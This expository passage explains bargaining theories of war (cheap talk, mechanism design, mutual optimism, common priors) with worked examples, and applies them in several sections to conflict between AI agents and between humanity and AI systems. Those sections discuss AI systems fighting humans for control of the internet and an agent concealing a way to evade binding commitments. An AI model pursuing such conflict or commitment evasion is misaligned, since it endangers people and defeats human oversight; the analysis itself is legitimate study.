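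War can itself be a signal. Some scholars explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to avoid looking unwilling to fight elsewhere. Small nations such as Finland have fought wars they were likely to lose, and Fearon suggests that doing so can earn them a reputation for being hard to subdue. A state that is stronger than others realize may also fight to prove it, because others would not believe it if it simply said so.

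Signaling peaceful intent can also be risky. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two players can attack only if they have first mobilized. A player can show that it wants peace by not mobilizing, but this leaves it defenseless if the other is an aggressor. Players that would lose relatively little by attacking therefore mobilize as a precaution. If two such players meet, each takes the other's mobilization as a sign of hostility and attacks, even though neither wanted a war.

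*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies a similar model, adapted from later work by Fearon, to states competing to build powerful AI. Here the private information is whether the state that gains a decisive advantage would use it to violate the other's sovereignty. A state that would not do so wants its rival to know this beforehand, because the rival may otherwise start a preventive conflict.

### The July crisis of 1914

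Fearon uses the weeks before the First World War to illustrate how warnings lose credibility. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. On July 21, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to give it whether or not it was true. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

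When the ambassador reported on July 26 that Britain might join France and Russia in a war, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg did not take this as proof of British intentions. He told his assistant that Britain and France might promise to support Russia without believing that Germany would fight, treating Germany's position as "a bluff which they answer with a counterbluff."

Bethmann also had reason to hide how strongly Germany backed Austria. If this became known, Germany would look like the aggressor, which could cost him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. Fearon suggests that this may have kept the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, from seeing the need for a stronger warning until July 29.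 By then, Austria and Germany had taken steps that made it harder to back down.

Costly signals were available by this stage, but Fearon argues that relatively few were enough to commit both sides to war, because leaders believed that striking first was a great advantage.

German officials discounted Russian warnings for the reason the cheap-talk result predicts, so the record fits that part of the theory well. It is weaker evidence that private information was decisive, because German leaders also feared Russia's growing strength.

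### Whether observers could predict particular wars

Private information and incentives to misrepresent it are always present in international politics, so Fearon accepts that they cannot by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. But he expects models of the mechanism to identify the conditions under which they lead to war.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued more pessimistically that if wars result from uncertainty and bluffing, the outbreak of a particular war belongs in a statistical model's error term, however good the data are. The error term represents everything that the model's measured variables do not explain. Suppose that some visible fact about B suggests it will resist. A can see it too and will adjust its demand. Whether war follows then depends on something A could not see when it made the demand, so an observer who knows no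 more than A cannot predict the result either. Gartzke compared A to an archer who has corrected for everything that consistently affects the arrow's flight, so the remaining misses have no pattern the archer could use.

In the worked case, A knows that its demand has a 37.5% chance of leading to war. But A cannot tell a B with a cost of 0.14, which will fight, from one with a cost of 0.16, which will not.

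Gartzke also claims, incorrectly, that states facing this kind of uncertainty should fight about half the time, so that the best predictions of which crises become wars will be little better than chance. In his proof, A demands what the average B would just accept, which is the best demand only if fighting costs A nothing. In his own example, the sides contest $100, fighting costs A $20, and B's cost is spread evenly between zero and some limit no higher than $50. With those numbers, Claim 2 gives a chance of war of at most 30%. A will therefore fight less than half the time if it takes its own losses into account, even if it does not overestimate its opponents.

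Observers can therefore learn something about how often wars occur, even if they cannot say which disputes will lead to one. In the worked case, the chance of war falls by a third when A's cost rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and outsiders may be able to see A's cost. Gartzke accepts that researchers can identify states with no reason or no means to fight, and can compare pairs of states that differ in how uncertain they are about each other or in how well they can signal. He also exempts wars caused by commitment problems, and says without argument that these are rare.

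His argument also implies that if the same visible conditions sometimes lead to war and sometimes to peace, a detailed history of one war cannot establish that those conditions were enough to cause it. Gartzke recommends large samples that include crises in which nobody fought. By that standard, July 1914 can illustrate how incentives to misrepresent private information operate, but estimating how often they lead to war requires a larger sample.

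### What AI agents might not know about each other

An AI agent's private information could include its capabilities, how much it would lose from a conflict and how much it values the thing in dispute. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) examines such uncertainties in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, though the parties in his paper are humanity and a set of AI systems with conflicting goals, the ability to reason strategically and roughly human-level power.

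Goldstein argues that people and AI systems would find it unusually hard to judge who would win a war between them. They have never fought one, so there is no record to consult. Benchmarks measure the share of test questions a system answers correctly, and there is no obvious way to convert this into a chance of victory. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm an AI system. AI systems may also care little about territory or physical resources, so a conflict could instead be over access to crucial information or control of large parts of the internet. An AI system's plans emerge from training rather than being written by developers, so people have little insight into how it will pursue its goals, and its behavior may change in unfamiliar conditions.

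He considers the objection that if victory is hard to predict, it may be equally hard for both sides, so they could still agree on the odds. The worked case supports it. If B did not know its own cost either, it would have to act on the average, 0.2. A could demand just under 0.7, B would accept, and there would be no war. Facts that are hard to measure create the kind of risk Fearon describes only if one side knows more about them than the other.

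Goldstein replies that people and AI systems may reason from evidence in very different ways, that people may be overconfident because they assume AI systems will always be docile, and that bluffing may be more effective when so little is known to begin with. Bluffing is part of Fearon's mechanism, but the other two replies concern disagreements that can arise even when neither side is hiding anything.

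Some of these considerations apply less to two AI agents, which might run at similar speeds, have similar weaknesses and interpret evidence in similar ways, especially if they were trained alike. Other difficulties would remain. Two newly developed agents would have no history of conflict with each other, and each might have private test results or plans that would affect a fight. Each might also know better than its opponent how much it wanted the prize.

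Two readers of an online introduction to Goldstein's paper raised further objections. One doubted that there would be a single human side and a single AI side. Goldstein answered that the analysis requires only that one AI system, or several acting together, have enough power to compete with states. The objection has little force against a model of two individual agents. The other reader questioned whether anyone could negotiate with a dangerous AI system any more than with a hurricane. If no one could, the calculated risk described here would not arise, because it requires B to compare A's demand with its own prospects in a fight.

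If two AI agents did bargain, the one receiving the demand would have the same reason as Fearon's states to overstate its resolve, and an honest agent would have trouble being believed. In the worked case, if B could prove its cost was 0.05, it would face a demand of 0.55, which it could accept. If the other agent cannot check B's values or capabilities, the same B will face the demand of 0.65 and fight.

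## Whether any negotiating procedure can rule out conflict

In the worked case, A's best demand carried a risk of war. That risk may have come from the procedure, which let A make one final demand. If a mediator had proposed an equal split instead, both sides would have accepted it, whatever B's cost was.

A better procedure cannot always prevent conflict. In Myerson's example of a seller and a buyer, even under the best plan available to a mediator, a beneficial sale fails to happen with probability 1/12. Determining whether the procedure or the information is the obstacle requires comparing all possible procedures, including untried ones.

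### Comparing every procedure at once

Economists make this comparison using mechanism design. A mechanism is a set of rules that determines what each party may do and what outcome follows. The rules might allow a single offer, months of haggling, or reports to a mediator.

There are infinitely many possible mechanisms, but the revelation principle, which Myerson and several other economists found independently in the 1970s, narrows the search to those in which agents truthfully report their types to a mediator. For any equilibrium under any set of rules, a trusted mediator can reproduce the outcome by privately asking each agent for its type and then doing on its behalf what an agent of that type would have done under those rules. If an agent could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained under the original rules by acting as a different type would, so the original behavior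 would not have been an equilibrium.

Myerson's seller and buyer illustrate this. If the mediator sets the price halfway between the reported values, then in one equilibrium the seller always claims that the object is worth $80 to it, and the buyer reports honestly. They trade at $90 whenever the buyer's value is $100, and otherwise do not trade. A mediator could get the same result without lying by either party if it ignored the seller's report and set the price at $90.

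It is therefore enough to examine procedures in which each agent does best by being honest. If none of these always ends in agreement, no equilibrium of any other procedure does either, however long the parties talk. The principle does not cover agents out of equilibrium, such as the two that clash in the basic 80/20 game.

### The limits of bargaining over a sale

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, used this method to prove the best-known impossibility result about bargaining. One trader owns an object that the other may want to buy. Their theorem has five conditions:

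- Each trader knows its own value for the object. The other trader knows only the range in which that value lies and how likely each part of the range is, and every part has some probability. The two values are independent.
- The two ranges overlap, so a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Both traders are risk-neutral.
- Either trader can refuse to take part if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose.
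- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

The proof calculates how much profit the traders must receive to have no reason to misreport their values. A buyer with value v could claim a slightly lower value, v − ε. It would then get the object as often, and pay as much, as a buyer whose value really was v − ε, but the object would be worth ε more to it. To prevent this, the procedure must give the buyer with value v more profit than the buyer with value v − ε, by at least ε times the probability that the lower-value buyer gets the object. Adding up these differences from the lowest value gives the smallest profit that each type of buyer must receive. The same argument applies to the seller.

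Suppose the seller's and the buyer's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For every worthwhile sale to happen, a buyer with value v must get the object with probability v, so its profit must be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values of v. The seller's profit must also average at least 1/6, for a total of 1/3. But the expected gain from all worthwhile sales is only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6. In general, the shortfall is the integral of F₁(t)[1 − F₂(t)] over the overlap between the ranges, where F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the chances that the seller's and the buyer's values are below t. The shortfall is positive whenever the ranges overlap.

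Real procedures can get fairly close to the limit. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analyzed a double auction, in which the buyer and seller submit sealed offers and trade at the average of the two if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. With the same evenly spread values, there is an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4 and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12. They then trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. For example, a seller with a value of 0.5 asks for about 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55, so they fail to trade even though a sale would create a gain of 0.2.

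A sale is worthwhile half the time, but in this equilibrium it happens only 9/32 of the time. The lost sales are the least valuable ones, so the traders still get expected gains of 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any voluntary procedure does better. In a broader class of cases, McAfee (2007) found in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that traders lose at most half of the possible gains to private information if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

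The condition that every value in the range is possible matters. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Only a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3 should trade, and a fixed price of 2 suits them both, so the failure disappears. The failure remains in Myerson's example, where a seller at $80 needs a price of at least $80 and a buyer at $20 needs one of at most $20. But if the trader whose value is $20 or $100 owned the object instead, the only worthwhile sale would be from an owner at $20 to a buyer at $80, and a fixed price of $50 would suit both. Whether private information blocks agreement can thus depend on who owns the object at the start.

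*Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists other conditions that can make efficient trade possible, including markets with very many buyers and sellers and, in some cases, an uninformed third party that can absorb surpluses and shortfalls of money. Two agents bargaining alone over a disputed prize have neither a large market nor such a third party.

### Private information about strength

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not carry over directly to conflict. Its proof depends on the possibility that the seller values the good more than the buyer does, in which case no sale should happen. A peaceful settlement, however, always avoids the losses from fighting, so some procedure may be able to guarantee peace, depending on what the agents are uncertain about.

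Suppose that A and B contest a prize worth 1, and a fight costs each of them 0.05. B knows whether it is weak, with a 0.3 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.7 chance. A thinks these are equally likely. A procedure that never led to war would have to give B the same share on average whatever B claimed about its strength, since otherwise B would always make the claim that brought it more. A strong B expects 0.65 from a fight, so the share would have to be at least 0.65. A would then get at most 0.35, but it expects 0.45 from fighting a B of unknown strength. No procedure can guarantee peace here, because no division gives both A and a strong B as much as they expect from fighting.

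Baliga and Sjöström derive the general condition. No procedure can rule out war if the combined cost of fighting is less than the gap between the strong and the weak B's chances of winning, multiplied by the probability that B is weak. Here the combined cost is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2. By their formula, the lowest chance of war that any procedure could achieve in this example is 1/3. In the procedure that achieves it, B gets about 0.38 without a fight if it says it is weak. If it says it is strong, it gets 0.65 with probability 1/3 and has to fight with probability 2/3. That risk is just enough to stop a weak B from claiming to be strong. If each side's cost were 0.1 instead of 0.05, a strong B would settle for 0.6 and A for 0.4, and peace would be possible.

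In *Conflict and the Social Contract*, Bester and Wärneryd (2006) model two agents that each have private information about their own strength. A fight destroys a fixed fraction of the contested prize, and the winner takes the rest. Each agent's strongest possible type expects a certain payoff from fighting an opponent of unknown strength. Bester and Wärneryd prove that a procedure can guarantee peace if and only if these two payoffs add up to no more than the whole prize. When they do, a fixed division that ignores the agents' types is enough.

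Suppose, for example, that two agents are dividing 100 units and each is equally likely to be weak or strong. A strong agent beats a weak one 80% of the time, and equals have even chances. A strong agent that does not know its opponent's type therefore wins 65% of the time. If a fight destroys 20 units, it expects 0.65 × 80 = 52. Two strong agents would each require 52 to settle, and there are only 100 units to divide. Bester and Wärneryd's formulas for the symmetric two-type case give the lowest chance of conflict at each level of destruction:

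| Units a fight destroys | Lowest possible chance of conflict | Expected loss in units |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 0 |
| 20 | 14% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 60% | 6.0 |
| 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 74% | 0.7 |

Conflict is harder to prevent when fighting destroys less. As the amount destroyed approaches zero, the chance of conflict in this example approaches 75%, so only pairs of weak agents never fight. When strength varies continuously, the chance approaches 100%. The expected loss still shrinks eventually, because each unpreventable fight destroys so little.

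Peace is also harder to guarantee when opponents are more likely to be weak. If each agent in the example had an 80% chance of being weak, a fight would have to destroy about 32 units, rather than 23, for a peaceful procedure to exist. A strong agent expects more from fighting when its opponent is probably weak, so it demands more to settle. Bester and Wärneryd also show that better information about an opponent's strength makes peace easier if extra strength brings diminishing returns.

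The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay reached similar conclusions about war in 2009 and 2011. Drawing on them and on Bester and Wärneryd, Baliga and Sjöström conclude in their survey that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the balance of power is private information. They state this without qualification in their abstract, but their theorems apply only when the losses from fighting are small enough relative to the uncertainty about how far hidden strengths could shift the odds. If two sides agree that they are almost equally strong, an almost equal split will satisfy both. This contradicts Blainey's view that war is most likely between sides of similar strength.

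### When a peaceful procedure exists

In Bester and Wärneryd's model, both agents will always accept an equal split if a fight would destroy more than half of the prize, because even an agent certain to win would get less than half by fighting. The clash in the 80/20 game destroys 90 of the 100 units, so hidden strength of this kind could not by itself make that clash unavoidable. When both sides know how destructive a fight would be, the theorem therefore applies least to the most destructive conflicts.

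Agents can also avoid conflict, however small their positive costs of fighting, if they know the balance of power and are uncertain only about each other's costs. Each can take a share equal to its chance of winning, which lies inside the bargaining range whatever the costs are. Baliga and Sjöström credit this result to Fey and Ramsay. It explains why an equal split would have kept the peace in the worked case. If striking first brings no advantage, the agents do not need an enforceable treaty, since neither would gain by attacking.

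But A might not agree to use that procedure, even though it guarantees peace, because A expects 0.556 from its final demand and only 0.5 from the equal split. Preventing war in this case requires changing who controls the procedure or compensating A.

Private strength is a harder problem because the agents can't solve it by choosing a better procedure. Even the figures in the table are optimistic, since they hold only if agents keep to a procedure once they have accepted it. When a fight destroys 20 units, the best procedure gives a strong agent about 60 units if it meets a weak one. If the terms reveal that the opponent is weak, the strong agent can expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 units from attacking. Fey and Ramsay pointed out that negotiations can create a motive for war by revealing such information. Baliga and Sjöström report that Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) solved this problem with a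 mediator whose recommendations conceal enough of what the mediator has learned. Without such a mediator or a means of enforcement, the lowest achievable chance of conflict may be higher.

These results also assume that an agent cannot prove its type, an assumption that verifiable disclosure would remove.

### What "inefficient" means when agents can lie

When a fight destroys 20 units, the best procedure in the example has two strong agents fight with probability 4/7. Each expects 40 units from the fight, while an equal split would have given each 50. Once both know that the other is strong, they can see that the fight was a waste. Replacing this fight with an equal split may seem to improve the procedure.

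But weak agents would then claim to be strong. In a fight with a strong agent, a weak one expects only 0.2 × 80 = 16 units, so it expects to lose 34 units by fighting instead of splitting equally, whereas a strong agent expects to lose 10. The threat of a fight therefore does more to deter weak agents from lying than to deter strong agents from taking part. Without this threat, the procedure could not give strong agents the larger shares they require, and they would refuse to take part.

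Like the lost sales in Myerson's example, the fight is inefficient ex post, but it occurs under the best arrangement these agents can achieve, which here is the one with the lowest chance of conflict.

Baliga and Sjöström extend the idea to private information about costs. In their version with two possible costs, no procedure that B would accept and answer honestly gives A a higher expected payoff than making a final demand. The demand is therefore incentive-efficient at the interim stage even when it leads to war, which is why they write that "war is not a puzzle" from this perspective.

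This claim is weaker than the result about private strength, which is that when strength is private and fighting destroys little, every arrangement the two agents could accept includes some risk of war. Here, the best available arrangement for A includes war, but the agents' information does not make war unavoidable. The peaceful division is also incentive-efficient, since it wastes nothing. The two procedures differ in who benefits, and calling both efficient means only that A would lose by moving from its final demand to the peaceful division.

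### Agreeing before the facts are known

In all of these impossibility results, an agent learns its own type before deciding whether to take part. Without that condition, many of the obstacles disappear. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had found incentive-compatible procedures that are always efficient and need no outside money. However, some traders who know their own values can expect to lose under them.

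Before either knows its value, the traders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 could sign a contract under which every worthwhile sale takes place and each expects a profit of 1/12, or about 0.083. The double auction gives each about 0.070, so both would sign. But to cover the shortfall of 1/6, the contract has to charge each trader an average of 1/12 regardless of its value. A buyer who already knew its value was below about 0.41 would expect to lose and would refuse to sign, as would a seller who knew its value was above about 0.59.

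Whether an agent prefers conflict can likewise depend on whether it knows its own strength. The two agents dividing 100 units would both accept an equal split if they did not yet know how strong they were. But an agent that knows it is strong and expects 52 from a fight will refuse a split that gives it 50, like the agent with the hidden advantage in the 80/20 game.

In the worked case, early agreement can also compensate A. Before B learns its cost of fighting, it expects about 0.378 under A's final demand, so it would prefer a binding split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, with no risk of war. A would prefer this split too. After B learns its cost, it will refuse the split if that cost is below 0.1, because fighting is then worth more than 0.4 to it.

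Crawford identified another disadvantage of late agreement: agents can reveal private information while they argue about which procedure to use. For example, if an agent insists on a procedure that favors strong agents, the other agent has reason to think it is strong before the procedure begins. This can limit what the agents can achieve by contract. Agents that commit before they have private information have nothing to reveal, and some argue that they can reach an incentive-efficient result.

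Crawford also found that agents can avoid this disadvantage under at least one set of rules for choosing a mechanism, which lets agents that already have their private information achieve the same incentive-efficient results as agents that committed earlier. However, incentive-efficient results can still involve conflict, as A's final demand shows.

An early contract helps only if it still binds an agent that later finds it could do better by fighting.

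## Disagreement about who would win

The impossibility results assumed that agents disagree about the odds of winning a fight only when they have different information. Many accounts of war describe a simpler situation, in which both sides expect to do well, so neither offers terms the other will accept. Blainey thought most wars begin this way. Political scientists call this explanation mutual optimism.

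### When optimism removes every deal

Suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at p_A and B puts its own at p_B. The prize is worth 1, and fighting costs them c_A and c_B. A will not settle for less than p_A − c_A, and B will not settle for less than p_B − c_B. No division satisfies both if these minimums add up to more than 1, which happens when

p_A + p_B − 1 > c_A + c_B

The left side is the amount by which the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1. It is zero when the agents agree on the odds, and any increase narrows the bargaining range by the same amount.

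In the game over $100 in which a fight costs each side $20, some deal is acceptable to both sides unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.4. If both put their chances at 0.6, each wants at least $40, so both would accept an even split. If both put them at 0.75, each wants at least $55, and no split gives both enough. If both are certain of victory, as in Fearon's extreme case, the estimates add up to 2, so a deal is possible only if a fight would cost the two sides a combined $100 or more.

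Fey and Ramsay (2007) point out in *Mutual Optimism and War* that mutual optimism does not require both sides to think they will probably win. Suppose a fight over $100 costs each side only $5. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts its own at 0.4, A wants at least $70 and B wants at least $35. These demands add up to more than $100, so they will fight, even though B thinks it will probably lose.

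### The Russo-Japanese War

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. At the imperial council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff estimated even odds if Japan attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" means about 0.95, the two estimates add up to 1.45. In that case, no deal was preferable to war for both sides if their combined costs of fighting were less than 45% of the prize's value.

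Fearon attributes much of this disagreement to private information. Japan's far better intelligence service had given its military a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia. Japanese leaders also knew more than outsiders did about their own largely untested army and the reforms of the previous decade, though Britain, a recent ally of Japan, was the main exception among the European powers.

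Japan made repeated offers over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, and most historians think it would have compromised if Russia had done the same. Japan might therefore have gained by convincing the Russians that they were overconfident. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese forces, and revealing its plans for winning would have made Japan less likely to win.

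Russia and Japan clearly disagreed about the odds, but their disagreement may not have ruled out a deal. The tsar's advisers saw an Asian war as a costly diversion of resources, so Russia's expected costs may have been high enough to leave room for a settlement. They also refused concessions partly because they wrongly thought Japan would not dare to attack. A state can misjudge what its opponent will tolerate even when a mutually acceptable deal exists.

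### Whether rational agents can agree to disagree

Two sides might disagree about the odds because emotion biases them, because war is too complex for them to analyze fully, or because each has private information. Fearon counts only the last as fully rational. He relies on the Harsanyi doctrine, named after the economist John Harsanyi, which holds that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. On this view, military analysts who draw different conclusions from the same facts must have limited powers of reasoning.

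In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two agents have a common prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose it is common knowledge that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. In every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, A's private information would lead it to estimate 0.7, so A's average chance of winning across all these situations is also 0.7. The same argument applied to B's estimate gives an average of 0.4. But agents with a common prior must calculate the same average over the same set of situations, so the two estimates cannot both be common knowledge.

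The theorem allows rational agents to hold different estimates as long as those estimates are not common knowledge. It also assumes a common prior. Fey and Ramsay defend that assumption by treating every source of disagreement, including personal background, as private information. On this view, agents with no private information must agree, because nothing else makes their beliefs differ.

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Stephen Morris criticized the assumption that agents start from the same prior. The usual theory of rational choice requires an agent to have consistent probabilities and to update them correctly on new evidence. Two agents can do both and still start from different priors. Economists let agents have different preferences without demanding a reason, and Morris did not think rationality required economists to treat priors differently.

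Morris seems right about what rationality requires, but how much rational agents will disagree in practice depends on how much evidence they share. Two states that disagree about who would win a war cannot fight it a thousand times to find out, the way two people could toss a coin a thousand times to check whether it is fair.

### The dispute over mutual optimism

Fey and Ramsay argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational states, and illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 unit from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

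Alice might want to play if she rolls a 4, since a random opponent is more likely to have a lower number than a higher one. But Bob would decline with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, Alice can at best tie. Both should therefore decline with a 4. Each can then infer that an opponent who agrees has a 5 or a 6, so neither should play with a 5 either. A player with a 6 could then only face another 6, tie, and lose the fee, so nobody plays.

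Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for states with a common prior. War occurs only if both states stand firm, and both know when it is about to occur. Either state can choose a settlement instead, on terms that may depend on the facts but not on how the states have behaved. If war did occur in some situations, each state would have to expect, on average across those situations, more from war than from the settlement. But the states' chances of winning add up to 1, as do their shares of the settlement, and war has a cost, so they cannot both gain from war.

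The result still holds if leaders make certain errors, such as ignoring unwelcome news. Fey and Ramsay also say that it extends to different priors, and they show that a model with different priors is strategically equivalent to one in which agents share a prior but process information imperfectly. However, this extension is limited, and they accept that some pairs of priors could lead to war.

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied in 2011 that war does not occur in this model because either state can impose peace. In one of their examples, each state has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1, and war costs each 1/4, so war is worth 1/4 to each. If the settlement gives one state 4/5 and the other 1/5, the second state would rather fight, but it cannot, because the first chooses to negotiate. Slantchev and Tarar think a sensible model of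 a crisis should let a state fight if the terms are worse for it than war.

They also doubt that the logic of betting applies to crises. A gambler who has rolled a six wants to look weak so that the other player will play, whereas a strong state wants to look strong so that it can get better terms without fighting. Weak states want to look strong too, so an opponent's apparent willingness to fight is weaker evidence of its strength than Bob's willingness to play is of a high roll.

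In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, A makes a final offer to B without knowing whether B is strong or weak, though B knows. They call A optimistic if it is confident enough that B is weak to make an offer only a weak B would accept, and they call B optimistic if it is strong. War occurs if and only if both are optimistic.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) object that this definition makes A's optimism about whether B will accept its offer, rather than about whether A would win a war. They say that mutual optimism exists in bargaining only when no division is acceptable to both sides, which is the condition given above.

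The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose B would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A can offer B 0.6, which B will always accept, or 0.2, which B will accept only if it is weak. The lower offer is better for A if A believes the probability that B is strong is below two thirds.

If A thinks B is strong with probability 0.6, it estimates its own chance of winning at 0.46, while a strong B estimates its own at 0.7. These estimates add up to 1.16, which exceeds 1 by less than the combined cost of fighting, 0.2, so both would prefer a split of 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B to fighting. A still makes the low offer, and a strong B fights. This is mutual optimism by Slantchev and Tarar's definition but not by the other. If A put the probability that B is strong below 0.5, it would be mutual optimism by both.

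Fey and Ramsay also argued that A stops being optimistic as soon as B refuses the offer, because the refusal reveals that B is strong. A would then rather make a better offer, but the game's rules do not allow this. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this argument depends on B having only two possible strengths. With three, a refusal may rule out only the weakest, and A could still prefer another risky offer to one that guarantees peace. They add that if A could always reopen talks to stop a war, it would never have to concede anything.

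War can occur even when neither side is optimistic. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) describes two states that will split a prize worth 1 equally unless one of them attacks. Each has a one-in-three chance of a hidden weakness. A state without the weakness beats a state with it 65% of the time, and all other pairs have even odds. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, a state without the weakness values a war against an unknown opponent at 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45, so it prefers the equal split.

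Yet in one equilibrium, every state without the weakness attacks. A state's choice matters only if its opponent does not attack, and in this equilibrium only weak opponents hold back. War against a weak opponent is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, so attacking is better. But the game also has a peaceful equilibrium, and the example does not explain why the states would end up in the violent one.

Slantchev and Tarar show that rational agents can fight when both are optimistic about winning. The fighting results from the same calculated risk as in Fearon's model, which agents can take even when their estimates leave room for a deal. If the agents had a common prior and their estimates were common knowledge, the estimates would be consistent by Aumann's theorem, and some deal would be better for both than fighting. Estimates that are common knowledge can therefore rule out every deal only if the agents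 have different priors.

### When both sides prefer to fight

Suppose A and B have shared all their evidence about the fight over $100, and each still puts its own chance of winning at 0.8. If fighting costs each of them $20, both expect to get $60 from it. No fixed division of the $100 gives both that much, and in this sense the fight is efficient ex ante by the agents' own beliefs.

After the fight, the winner is up $80 and the loser is down $20. Both would have been better off if the winner had taken the $100 without a fight. The combined payoff is $60 whoever wins, so an observer would expect the fight to lose the two sides $40 compared with a peaceful division, whatever odds the observer assigned. By A's estimate of the odds, the fight is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, while B's estimate gives the reverse.

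The fight is efficient ex ante only if the agents have no cheaper way to learn who would win. If they had a simulation that both trusted, they could agree to give the whole $100 to whichever side won it. Each would expect $80 from this agreement, compared with $60 from fighting and $50 from a coin toss. This is consistent with the classical result that ex ante efficiency implies ex post efficiency, because that result applies when agreements can depend on every relevant fact, including who would win.

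### Spurious unanimity

Economists usually treat a unanimous preference as a strong reason to favor an option. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler challenged this in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) with the example of two men who agree to a duel because each is confident he will win.

Suppose each man values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0, and losing at −5, and each puts his own chance of winning at 0.9. The duel is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to each, so both prefer to go ahead. But one man will win and the other will lose, so their combined payoff is certain to be −4.

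The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The men disagree about who will win and about who should win, and these two disagreements happen to make both of them prefer to fight. If either man adopted the other's beliefs while keeping his own desires, he would refuse to fight. Mongin argued that unanimity of this kind has much less moral force.

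The two men cannot both be right about the odds, and at any single set of odds at least one of them would do better to stay at home. The duel is therefore not good for both men, though there may still be a reason not to interfere, since each may be entitled to act on his own judgment and stopping the duel would override both of them.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that unanimous preferences should bind a social decision-maker only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. They proved that, under this weaker rule and the usual assumptions about rational choice, the decision-maker should use a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities. In the $100 example, a decision-maker who gave A and B equal weight would put each agent's chance of winning at 0.5 and reject the fight. The agents' shared preference for fighting is therefore a weak reason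 to let them fight, though it helps predict that they will.

### Optimism about bargaining power

Agents with different priors can still reach agreement. In *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003), Muhamet Yildiz studied agents who are too optimistic about how often they will get to make offers. He found that they agree immediately if they expect to remain optimistic for long enough.

Suppose two agents are dividing $100, each period of delay reduces its value by 10%, and each agent is always certain that it will make every future offer. Whoever makes the offer in the last period can claim everything. One period earlier, each agent therefore expects $90 from waiting, and no split can satisfy both. But seven periods before the last period, each expects only about $48 from waiting, so they can agree, and they would also agree at any earlier point.

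When plenty of time is left, the right to make the next offer is worth little, because an agent that expects to make it also knows that the other agent will still be optimistic then and will insist on nearly half. Each agent's optimism therefore limits what the other can hope to gain by waiting.

This result is less reassuring when agents are optimistic about winning a fight. In Yildiz's model, an agent can profit from making offers only if the other agent accepts them. An agent certain of winning a war expects to take the prize without the other's consent, so the other's stubbornness does not make fighting less attractive.

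### Whether AI agents would agree on the odds

An optimistic view of bargaining between AI systems is that they would eventually agree on every question of fact and differ only in what they want. They would then agree on how a war would probably go, divide their resources accordingly, and keep what the war would have destroyed.

Revealing evidence of an advantage can destroy the advantage, as it could have done for Japan in 1904. Suppose that A has discovered a flaw in B's defenses that raises A's chance of winning the $100 from 0.5 to 0.8, and that fighting costs each side $10. A wants at least $70. B does not know about the flaw and thinks the odds are even, so it wants at least $40. If A reveals the flaw to prove its strength, B can repair it, and fighting will then be worth only $40 to A.

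The agents could try to solve this with a binding agreement in which B promises A $75 if an inspection confirms the advantage. A would get more than the $70 it expects from fighting. B would keep $25, more than the $10 it could expect if A attacked while the flaw remained.

But B must commit to this before it learns what the flaw is, since otherwise it could repair the flaw and refuse to pay. Both agents must also trust the inspector with information that could decide a war. Even a vague claim of an advantage may prompt B to search for weaknesses. And if A's secret advantage is a way to evade commitments that appear binding, B cannot safely rely on any promise A makes in return.

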